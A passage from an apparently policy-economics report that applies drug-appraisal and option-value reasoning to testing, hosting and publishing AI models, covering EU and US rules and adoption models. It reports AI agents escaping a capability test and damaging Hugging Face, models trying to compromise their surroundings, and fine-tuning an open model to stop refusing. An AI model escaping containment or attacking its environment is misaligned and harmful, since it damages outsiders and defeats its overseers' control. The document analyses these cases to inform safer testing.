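A drug trial can injure or kill its participants, but the number of people enrolled usually limits the harm. In the bad case for the invented treatment from earlier sections, the cost was £3,000 per patient. The loss would be at most £3 million if a study gave the treatment to a thousand patients, compared with £300 million if all 100,000 patients got it. Participants have also agreed to take the risk, and researchers can stop the trial if too many do badly. An appraiser who chooses "only in research" can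 therefore assume that the study is much less harmful than general use. Medicine has exceptions, such as live vaccines whose virus can spread from recipients to other people.

This assumption is much less safe for a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities. The number of agents in a test doesn't limit the damage, which depends on what they can reach if they get out. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Developers also reduce the safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so each task may be more dangerous in the test than in ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

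General use may still do more harm in total, because customers give a model far more tasks than testers do. If the risk per task is a hundred times lower but customers give the model a thousand times as many tasks of the same kind, general use causes ten times the expected harm. But most customers never ask a model to hack anything, so OpenAI's figure doesn't apply directly to their work.

The appraiser can deal with this by subtracting the expected harm of the research from the value of waiting. If a test would reveal for certain whether a model is worth releasing, then

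$$V_{\text{test first}} = (T - d)\,E\big[\max(b,\,0)\big] - C - qL$$

Here $T$ is how many months people would use the model if the developer released it today, $d$ is the delay in months before the test results arrive, and $b$ is the model's monthly net benefit to everyone, including any victims. The test costs $C$ and has a chance $q$ of harming outsiders, with an average loss of $L$ if it does. The ordinary drug calculation has no separate term for $qL$.

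Suppose a model would be in use for twelve months, and a test would take two months and cost £2 million. The model is equally likely to be worth £20 million a month or to do £30 million a month of net harm. Releasing it untested loses an average of £5 million a month, or £60 million in all. After a test, the developer would release it only in the good case, gaining an average of £10 million a month over the remaining ten months. Subtracting the cost of the test leaves £98 million.

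Now suppose the test has a 10% chance of doing £1.2 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of £120 million. The developer could spend another month improving the isolation and monitoring, which would reduce the chance to 1% and the expected harm to £12 million. The table gives the value of each option. "Release while testing" means the public uses the model until the test results are available.

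| Decision | Test harms nobody | 10% chance of harm | 1% chance, after another month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model in-house, no test | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Release without testing | −£60m | −£60m | −£60m |
| Release while testing | £88m | −£32m | £61m |
| Test first | £98m | −£22m | £76m |

If the test is harmless, the developer should test first. If the test has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the developer should neither test nor release the model, because the test's expected harm outweighs the value of its information. The extra month costs £10 million in delayed benefit but avoids £108 million of expected harm, which makes testing the best option again.

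When a model already looks good, a dangerous test can make releasing it untested the better option. If the probability of the good case is 0.7 instead of 0.5, releasing the model untested is worth £60 million on average. Releasing it while testing would be worth £148 million if the test were harmless, but the 10% risk of harm reduces this to £28 million. Better isolation reverses the ranking, because releasing the model while the developer prepares and runs a safer test is worth £127 million. A regulator that counts harm during research should therefore compare ways of running the test before it compares testing with release.

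These results depend on $q$ and $L$, which are both unknown. OpenAI has put no monetary value on the damage to Hugging Face, and several incidents in one summer are a poor guide to the worst that a more capable model might do. The calculation is still useful for judging precautions, even without an exact value for $L$. For example, a month's delay is worth accepting if it cuts a substantial chance of a very large loss by nine-tenths.

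A developer acting only for itself might also leave out $qL$, because most of that loss falls on others. In the example, it would calculate £98 million for the "test first" row and go ahead with the badly isolated test. OpenAI has borne some of the loss through its suspended training and the damage to its reputation. Whether it and other developers will have to bear more depends partly on the law.

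### Does the EU's research exemption cover such tests?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. But the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, says it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a test that was meant to be contained.

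On a narrow reading of the Act, OpenAI's main duties would not apply to the model that did most of the damage, because it was an internal research model that the company never sold. However, GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, and OpenAI had already begun to roll out GPT-5.6, at least to selected partners. If OpenAI had placed that model on the European market, it would find the exemption harder to claim for those agents.

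The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give developers enough legal certainty. If the exemption does cover escaped models, he said, the Act needs updating. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that nobody can read the Act as leaving an experimental agent unregulated once it operates in the real world.

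Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better. Lawmakers have good reason to keep ordinary laboratory work free of product rules, since developers might test less and know less about the models they release if every experiment carried heavy duties. That reason does not apply to a test that reaches other people's computers. But a rule that applies only after an escape would lead developers to isolate their tests properly only if they anticipated the penalty.

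A company generally needs permission from a regulator and an ethics committee before it gives an unlicensed drug to patients, so when an appraiser restricts a treatment to research, the patients who receive it are supervised more closely. An AI model kept in-house, however, may get less supervision than one released to the public. A regulator that tells a developer to wait and test would therefore need separate rules for the test, such as minimum standards of isolation, live monitoring and someone with authority to stop it.

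The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has also demanded documents from both companies over safety incidents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

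Formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission agrees, a developer would have to consider the harm a test might do to outsiders before running it, or risk a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

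## Releasing model weights that cannot be recalled

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can cut off customers' access at any time. In June 2026, Anthropic received the US government's order to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

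Nobody could carry out such an order for an open-weight model. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Customers can download its weights from Hugging Face, run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Hugging Face could delete the files, but everyone who already had a copy would keep it and could pass it on. They could also train a model like this to stop refusing dangerous requests without the developer seeing. The NHS could have stopped using the angina treatment, though it would have lost the price of its machines, but a developer cannot stop people from using weights it has published.

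### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In decisions about land, economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner who can preserve a wilderness now and develop it later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. If the owner expects to learn more about how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using a planned ring road through the forests around Paris. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral. The OECD calls the extra value "quasi-option value" and explains that it arises only when there is uncertainty,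 irreversibility and a chance to learn.

*Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies* (Palmer and Smith, 1999) brought the idea into HTA. In its example, a programme costs £4,500 at the start and then yields either £400 a year for ever, with probability 0.4, or £200 a year. The average yield is £280 a year, which is worth £5,600 today at a discount rate of 5%, so starting now gives an average net benefit of £1,100. If the health system instead waits a year and learns which yield is true, it starts the programme only if the yield is £400. The average net benefit is then £1,333 in today's money, which is £233 more than starting now, even though waiting delays the benefits.

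Palmer and Smith also calculated how far benefits should exceed costs before a health system commits itself. If the estimated value of a programme moves at random from year to year, with no trend, the required ratio of benefits to costs is

$$\frac{V^*}{I} = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2\rho}{\sigma^2}}$$

where $V^*$ is the lowest value at which starting immediately is best, $I$ the cost, $\rho$ the discount rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the yearly change in value. With a discount rate of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, benefits must exceed costs by 37%. A threshold of £20,000 per QALY would then fall to £14,600 for a programme that the health system could not undo. With a standard deviation of 20%, benefits would have to exceed costs by 86%. Estimates of a new AI model's value are probably much less stable than that.

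Palmer and Smith assumed that information arrives as time passes, but in medicine it often arrives only if somebody runs a study. Eckermann and Willan showed in *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) that, in that case, an analyst can estimate the option value of delay as the study's expected value of sample information (EVSI). If adoption is irreversible, waiting for a trial is better than adopting without one when EVSI exceeds the expected cost of the trial plus the expected benefit that patients lose while waiting.

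### The worked example with no way back

Suppose an AI model has the same figures as the invented treatment. It yields £40 million a year in the good case, which has a probability of 0.6, and does £30 million a year of net harm in the bad case. A £10 million study shows after three years which case is true. Ten years is a long life for an AI model, but the totals are the same if the amounts are per month, the model lasts ten months and the study takes three months.

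| Decision | Years 1–3 | Years 4–10 | Study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host the model and study it | £36m | £168m | −£10m | £194m |
| Wait for the study, then decide | £0 | £168m | −£10m | £158m |
| Publish the weights now, no study | £36m | £84m | £0 | £120m |
| Publish the weights now and study the model | £36m | £84m | −£10m | £110m |

Adding the study raised the value of approval from £120 million to £194 million for a drug, but lowers it to £110 million for published weights, because nobody can act on the result when it arrives. In the bad case, a model does £90 million of harm if a company hosts it and withdraws it after three years, and £300 million if its weights are published.

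By Eckermann and Willan's condition, waiting is better than publishing because the study's information is worth more than it costs to get. The information is worth £84 million. Getting it costs £46 million: £10 million for the study and £36 million in expected benefit that users lose in the first three years. The difference is £38 million, which is also the difference between £158 million and £120 million. Economists use "option value" for both the £84 million and the £38 million. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of learning if one waits, while the version from investment theory is that value minus the cost of waiting.

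### If a rival publishes anyway

A developer that waits keeps the choice open only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model. Suppose a rival does so immediately with probability $q$. The world then gets the benefits and harms of an irrevocable release whatever the developer decides, and the developer's study is wasted. The value of waiting, in millions of pounds, is

$$(1 - q) \times 158 + q \times 110 = 158 - 48q$$

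Publishing is worth £120 million whether or not the rival also publishes, so waiting is better if $q$ is below 38/48, or about 0.79.

This limit depends entirely on the £10 million wasted on the study. A developer that could cancel the study as soon as the rival published would get £$(158 - 38q)$ million from waiting, which is never less than £120 million. But these totals count benefits to everyone. A developer thinking of its own revenue would publish at a lower $q$, because it might lose customers to a rival that published first.

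With several rivals, $q$ is the chance that at least one of them publishes. If a developer has ten rivals and each has a 15% chance of publishing, $q$ is about 0.80, just enough to make publishing the better choice. Each rival can reason the same way, so all eleven might publish, leaving the world with £120 million instead of the £158 million it could have had if they had all waited. A rule that bound all of them would solve this problem, but a rule in one country might hardly lower $q$.

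"Somebody else will do it" is also a weaker argument than it sounds, because a rival's plans can remove a reason to wait but can't make a harmful release beneficial. Suppose the probability of the good case is only 0.4, so the model does £2 million a year of net harm on average. If a rival is certain to publish immediately, the developer does neither extra harm nor any good by publishing too. If the rival is only likely to publish, the developer risks causing a loss that might never have happened.

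### The American decision to monitor

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, used this idea to advise the White House on open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), considered the risks that open weights add to those of AI in general. The agency concluded that the government should not restrict open weights, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

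NTIA recommended monitoring instead. The government would collect evidence, if necessary by compelling audits and disclosures, and evaluate it against benchmarks. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, lists restricting access among the actions the government might eventually take. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that the agency admitted having "relatively little insight" into future open models. NTIA wanted the government to keep a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones.

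NTIA's plan looks like approval with research, but without the power to withdraw approval. Once a model's weights are public, new evidence about it has no value for the decision to publish it, as the £110 million row of the table shows. Monitoring is valuable for later decisions. If the study in the example also settled whether to publish a successor with the same figures, and its result arrived before that decision, the result would be worth £120 million for the successor alone. The plan could therefore have been well worth its cost, but only if the evidence arrived in time and somebody had the authority to stop the next release.

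The decision not to restrict open weights seems to have been right for the models of 2024. A year later, the open-weight models that OpenAI tested were still no better at hacking or dangerous biology than a closed model that OpenAI considered below its level for serious concern. A restriction would probably have prevented little harm, and users and researchers would have lost a good deal.

By 2026, the US government was paying more attention to testing models before release, but mainly closed ones. In June, President Trump signed an order that let officials examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House showed companies a voluntary testing framework in August that left out American open-weight models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*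 (2026) that open models might face testing later if their abilities jumped.

The exemption seems backwards. If testers miss a danger in a hosted model, the company can still restrict access. With open weights, the test before release is the last chance to act. Open models tend to be less capable, and a closed model with similar abilities is usually on sale already. The open version can still be harmful, because only the closed model has safeguards that users cannot remove. The White House may have come to a similar view. Nine days after the meeting with companies, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models.

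Washington also debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Even Anthropic, which sells closed models, had opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). There was no general ban on Chinese open-weight models either, although Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes bans on government purchases of them.

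### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before that, developers releasing open weights had mostly estimated possible harm by checking how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that such checks cover only the model as released, and a determined attacker can retrain it. They therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model to make it as dangerous as they could, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

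The researchers imagined an attacker with technical experts, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures in which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from security competitions.

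The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On a separate set of tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher on those tests than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when both had a browser.

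Retraining made hardly any difference to hacking ability. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk detection on a live system. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which extra training in hacking did not fix.

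Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do with open models in biology, but would not advance the frontier. This finding helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights.

The test was well suited to an irreversible decision because it came before the release and looked for the worst that somebody might do. It also had a real chance of changing the decision, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the team did not retrain the other open-weight models. It therefore underestimated what those models could do and probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

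Other weaknesses suggest instead that the test understated the risk. The training data were limited, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. More importantly, attackers can keep the weights indefinitely and apply methods invented after August 2025. OpenAI measured the worst case for that month, which may be well below the worst case over the model's life. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the test when methods improve and respond to the result.

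Relying on marginal risk has a further problem, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, because a series of releases can raise the total risk to a dangerous level even if no single release adds much. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists six important open-weight releases in 2025. If each had raised expected harm by 10% over the one before, expected harm would have grown by 77% in a year, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. The remedy, as with the newer multiple sclerosis drugs, is to compare each release with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival.

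### How soon rivals catch up

The rival in the example published its model immediately, but real rivals usually take a few months. Raschka (2026) measured the delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

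Mozilla estimates the delay at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. But an overall figure can hide large differences between abilities. Amazon (2026) reports that the model Ergo scored 74.2 on one coding test, slightly ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On a test of scientific work, Ergo scored 21.3 and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2. A regulator worried about biology would therefore need a separate estimate of the delay for that field.

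The delay matters to a leading developer deciding whether to publish its weights. If the example is measured in months, the model lasts ten and the study takes three. The developer has committed to the study, and with probability $q$ a rival publishes equivalent weights after a delay.

| When the rival publishes | Value of waiting if it does | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | £110m | 0.79 |
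| After 1 month | £98m | 0.63 |
| After 2 months | £86m | 0.53 |
| After 3 months | £74m | 0.45 |

A slower rival makes waiting less attractive here, because users go without the model for longer and the developer still cannot use the study's result. If a rival is certain to publish after three months, shortening the study from three months to one raises the value of waiting from £74 million to £122 million, slightly more than the £120 million from publishing immediately. The laboratory trial of novices took about eight months to produce published results, far longer than the three months assumed here.

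A developer has more time than the table implies if it begins its study before the closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier, so such a study can start well ahead of any rival. Three months may also be enough for defenders to fix the most serious flaws in their software, which would be useful even if the developer learned nothing from the study.

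By this reasoning, Amazon had little reason to delay releasing Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been available for four weeks and had a higher overall score, so Ergo probably added little to what an attacker could already do. Moonshot's decision to release Kimi K3.1 Pro mattered more, because a month later no other open-weight model had matched it on Raschka's index. Moonshot could have kept that level of ability from being openly available for at least a month by holding the model back.

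### The case for openness

The calculations so far have assumed that open and hosted models have the same benefits, which understates the benefits of open models. NTIA (2024) argued that open weights make AI more widely available to small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal, where a hosted model would not work.

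Outside researchers can examine and alter open weights, while the developer of a hosted model decides what they may see. In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024), the Open Technology Institute, a policy group in Washington, welcomed the benefits of open models to public safety and competition. The evidence that open models compete with closed ones is fairly good. Mozilla found that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues thought recent open models could do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic revenue. Security teams can also use an open model to look for flaws in their own software without being vetted by a company.

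Some users value open weights because nobody can take them away. A business running a downloaded model in June 2026 could keep working while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5. Amazon reports that customers wanted open weights for the control they provide. A regulator's power to withdraw a model is a risk to the people who rely on it, and an appraiser should count that risk against hosting.

How large would these benefits have to be? Suppose openness adds £$m$ million a year to the model in the worked example, in both the good case and the bad. Publishing the weights immediately is then worth $120 + 10m$. Hosting the model throughout and studying it is worth £194 million, so publishing is better if $m$ exceeds 7.4. But the developer can also host the model during the study and publish the weights only if the result is good:

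$$36 + 0.6 \times 7 \times (40 + m) - 10 = 194 + 4.2m$$

Immediate publication is better than hosting first only if $m$ exceeds about 12.8, which is more than the £12 million a year that the model is expected to yield without openness. A developer that hosts first can still publish later, but publication cannot be reversed. Weights are either public or not, so the choice lacks the intermediate steps found in economic models of gradual adoption, and hosting first is the nearest substitute for them.

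This argument assumes that hosting reveals what the developer needs to know. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces the information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. Releasing weights is sometimes such a commitment, because thousands of outsiders will try things that no developer would think of. However, a developer can learn a lot from its customers and from vetted researchers who study the weights under contract. Charlier's condition probably applies fully only to questions about open release itself, such as how quickly people remove the safeguards and what they do next.

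### Whether hosted models are reversible in practice

A host can switch off a model in hours, but customers may have come to depend on it. Palmer and Smith describe the same problem in medicine. Low set-up costs make a new screening programme look easy to stop, but if later evidence is unfavourable, patients may already expect the programme and the health service may find it impossible to withdraw.

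The shutdown of Fable 5 is only weak evidence about this. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier, so few businesses can have rebuilt their work around it, and they could return to the company's older models, which were still available. If a hospital or a bank had used a model for a year and had no tested replacement, losing it overnight might do more damage than the danger that prompted the withdrawal. In the worked example, waiting becomes better than hosting with research once stopping costs £90 million.

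A company will also hesitate to withdraw a profitable model that many customers depend on, and a government may hesitate to order it. In June the government did not hesitate, but its evidence may have been thin. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that had revealed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Still, officials who can order a withdrawal within hours can easily do so too soon, so an appraiser should allow for mistaken withdrawals as well as missed ones.

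Withdrawing a model also does not undo what people have already taken from it. Software that an attacker wrote with its help still works. Other companies can use a model's answers to train their own models, and Zhou reports that Anthropic complained in October 2026 of industrial-scale attempts to do this. The company responded with technical measures that make its models harder to copy, but it cannot retrieve answers they have already given. If somebody steals a hosted model's weights, the developer can no more recall them than if it had released them openly.

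A company that hosts a model can still restrict it without withdrawing it. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a separate program that screens for attempts to exploit software. Customers lost a small part of what the model could do. Changes like this sacrifice much less of a model's usefulness than withdrawal does, so a company can make them on weaker evidence and reverse them if they prove unnecessary.

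A regulator that relies on being able to have a model withdrawn should check that the company can withdraw it without too much disruption. It could require the company to keep an older model running as a replacement, and require hospitals and other essential services to practise switching to it. It could also limit how many such services depend on a new model until the first evidence is available. These precautions cost money, but without them a hosted model may become almost as hard to recall as published weights.

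## Economic models of adopting AI while learning about its harms

Some harms of AI may appear only once many people use it, so no earlier study would find them. Most of the examples so far have instead assumed that a study can produce results on schedule whether or not the public is using the AI system. Economists have built several models of how quickly a society should adopt a technology while still learning about its harms. The recommendations range from waiting for decades to adopting at once, mainly because the models differ in their assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

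### If time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster occurs at some unknown date, and from then on every sector that uses the technology does damage. Some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

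Evidence arrives with time, however many sectors have adopted. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming. A planner who counts everybody's gains and losses should let a sector use the new technology once

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > p\,\lambda\,\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} - \frac{(\alpha - \delta)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, $p$ is the probability that the technology is dangerous, $\lambda$ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck forever, in which case the sector loses the old technology's output and suffers damage, $\delta$ per unit of quality,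 that exceeds the new technology's output. $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and the formula implies that no sector should adopt in the first 18.

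If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology should take longer to spread everywhere because the damage grows with its abilities. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little of it, while a permanent disaster could destroy far more.

Private firms adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a social media company could profit from disinformation that does great harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on use, set separately for each sector to equal the expected harm that its firms ignore. If separate taxes are impractical, the regulator can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

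The model's weak point is its source of evidence, because it is hard to see how people would learn much about a technology's dangers in a year when nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used, which is fair for dangers that can be tested in a laboratory. But they leave deliberate experiments to future work, and the figures of 40 and 60 years depend on there being no such experiments.

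### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies to an earlier version of that paper by changing this one assumption. A planner chooses what share of the population uses AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people using it then, so the planner learns for certain whether AI is harmful if everyone uses it, and learns nothing if no one does.

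Let $b$ be the benefit per period if everybody uses AI, $d$ the damage if it is harmful (with $d$ larger than $b$), $p$ the probability that it is harmful, and $\beta$ the weight of the second period relative to the first. If the planner can withdraw AI, releasing it to everybody at once is best when

$$b - pd + \beta(1-p)\,b > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{(1+\beta)\,b}{d + \beta b}$$

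The term $b - pd$ is the expected payoff in the first period. The other term is the benefit in the second period, which the planner receives only if no harm has appeared. (Gans's draft prints the last denominator with a minus sign, but the payoff on the left requires a plus.) Suppose the benefit is £20 million, the damage is £50 million and the two periods count equally. Without learning, the planner should release AI only if the probability of harm is below 40%. With learning, the limit rises to 57%. Between 40% and 57%, the planner expects to lose money in the first period but accepts the loss in order to learn whether AI is harmful.

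When adoption is permanent, a planner who would otherwise have released AI to everybody may hold some of it back, and one who would otherwise have refused may release some of it to learn about its harms. Gans also considers laboratory evidence, which arrives without anyone having to use the AI. This evidence gives no reason to delay if adoption can be undone, but it favours delay if adoption is permanent, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

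So the disagreement is largely about which harms a laboratory can find. Economic Policy, which published Gans's paper, gives his examples in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*: misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. He is probably right that these are hard to assess without real use. Help with making a biological weapon is different, because researchers can study at least part of that harm in a trial and nobody would want to learn about it from general use.

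### Testing on some users first

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a developer decides whether to sell AI to households, and a regulator can limit the number of users. Both are unsure how much harm the AI does, but the developer is more optimistic. They can test the AI on a limited group in the first period, then release it to everybody or withdraw it in the second.

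If the expected benefit to society is positive, the regulator should allow full release at once, because it can still withdraw the AI later. If it is negative, the best number of test users is

$$n = \kappa\left(a\,\Lambda\,\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$. Here $N$ is the whole population and $\kappa$ is the number of users that would settle the question for certain. $\Lambda$ is the expected gain per person from an informed decision later, divided by the expected loss per person from using the AI now. The number $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly additional testers become less informative. With $a$ at one half, a test with a quarter of the users needed for certainty already has a 50% chance of producing an answer. This is the main difference from Gans's model, where a quarter of the users gives a 25% chance.

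Guerreiro and colleagues show that making developers pay for the harm they cause would work if developers and the regulator agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer isn't deterred by damages it doesn't expect to pay. A tax on expected harm could correct for this if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs. The regulator should therefore itself set the size of the test, and then approve or withdraw the AI based on the results.

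The first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) reached a different conclusion. It found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and favoured combining tests with liability. The ranking of policies changed between the two versions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

A newer model lets evidence come from both use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and that the firm gains more than society does if the technology is good or suffers less if it is bad. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows or wants within those assumptions, by limiting how far the firm may expand in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator does not need to set a minimum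 speed, since a firm stays below the limit only when it sees a risk in expanding, and society has at least as much reason to avoid that risk.

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Guerreiro and colleagues | Koh and Sanguanmoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Firms in each sector, under taxes or bans | A planner | A developer, under a limit on users | A firm, under a limit on expansion |
| What is uncertain | Whether a disaster will come | Whether use is harmful | How large the harm is | Whether the technology is good or bad |
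| What brings evidence | Time | Use | A test on some users | Use and time |
| What can be reversed | Use in some sectors | All use or none, depending on the case | All use | Nothing |
| Policy | Adopt slowly, safest sectors first | Adopt early if reversible, perhaps partly if not | Test, then approve or withdraw | Raise the limit as evidence allows |

### When a small first release is best

Gans's figures can show when it makes sense to start small. If everybody uses an AI model, it produces £20 million of benefit per period. It is equally likely to be harmless or to do £50 million of damage per period, a net loss of £30 million. There are two equal periods, and only using the model provides evidence about whether it is harmful.

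*Waiting* yields a total of zero. The regulator learns nothing in the first period, so at the start of the second the model still has an expected loss of £5 million and nobody releases it.

*Full release* loses £5 million on average in the first period and reveals the truth. If people can stop using the model, they continue only in the good case, so the second period gains £10 million on average and the total is £5 million. If they can't stop, the second period loses another £5 million on average and the total is −£10 million.

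A first release to 5% of users loses only £0.25 million on average in the first period. Suppose that if the model is harmful, this release exposes the harm with probability $s$, and that the regulator releases the model to everybody if no harm appears. The value in millions of pounds is

$$-0.25 + 10 - 15(1-s) = 15s - 5.25$$

if use can stop. If it can't, the first users go on suffering damage after the harm comes to light, which reduces the value to $14.25s - 5.25$.

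| First release | Use can stop | Use cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £0 |
| Everybody | £5m | −£10m |
| 5%, exposes harm half the time | £2.3m | £1.9m |
| 5%, exposes harm four times in five | £6.8m | £6.2m |
| 5%, always exposes harm | £9.8m | £9.0m |

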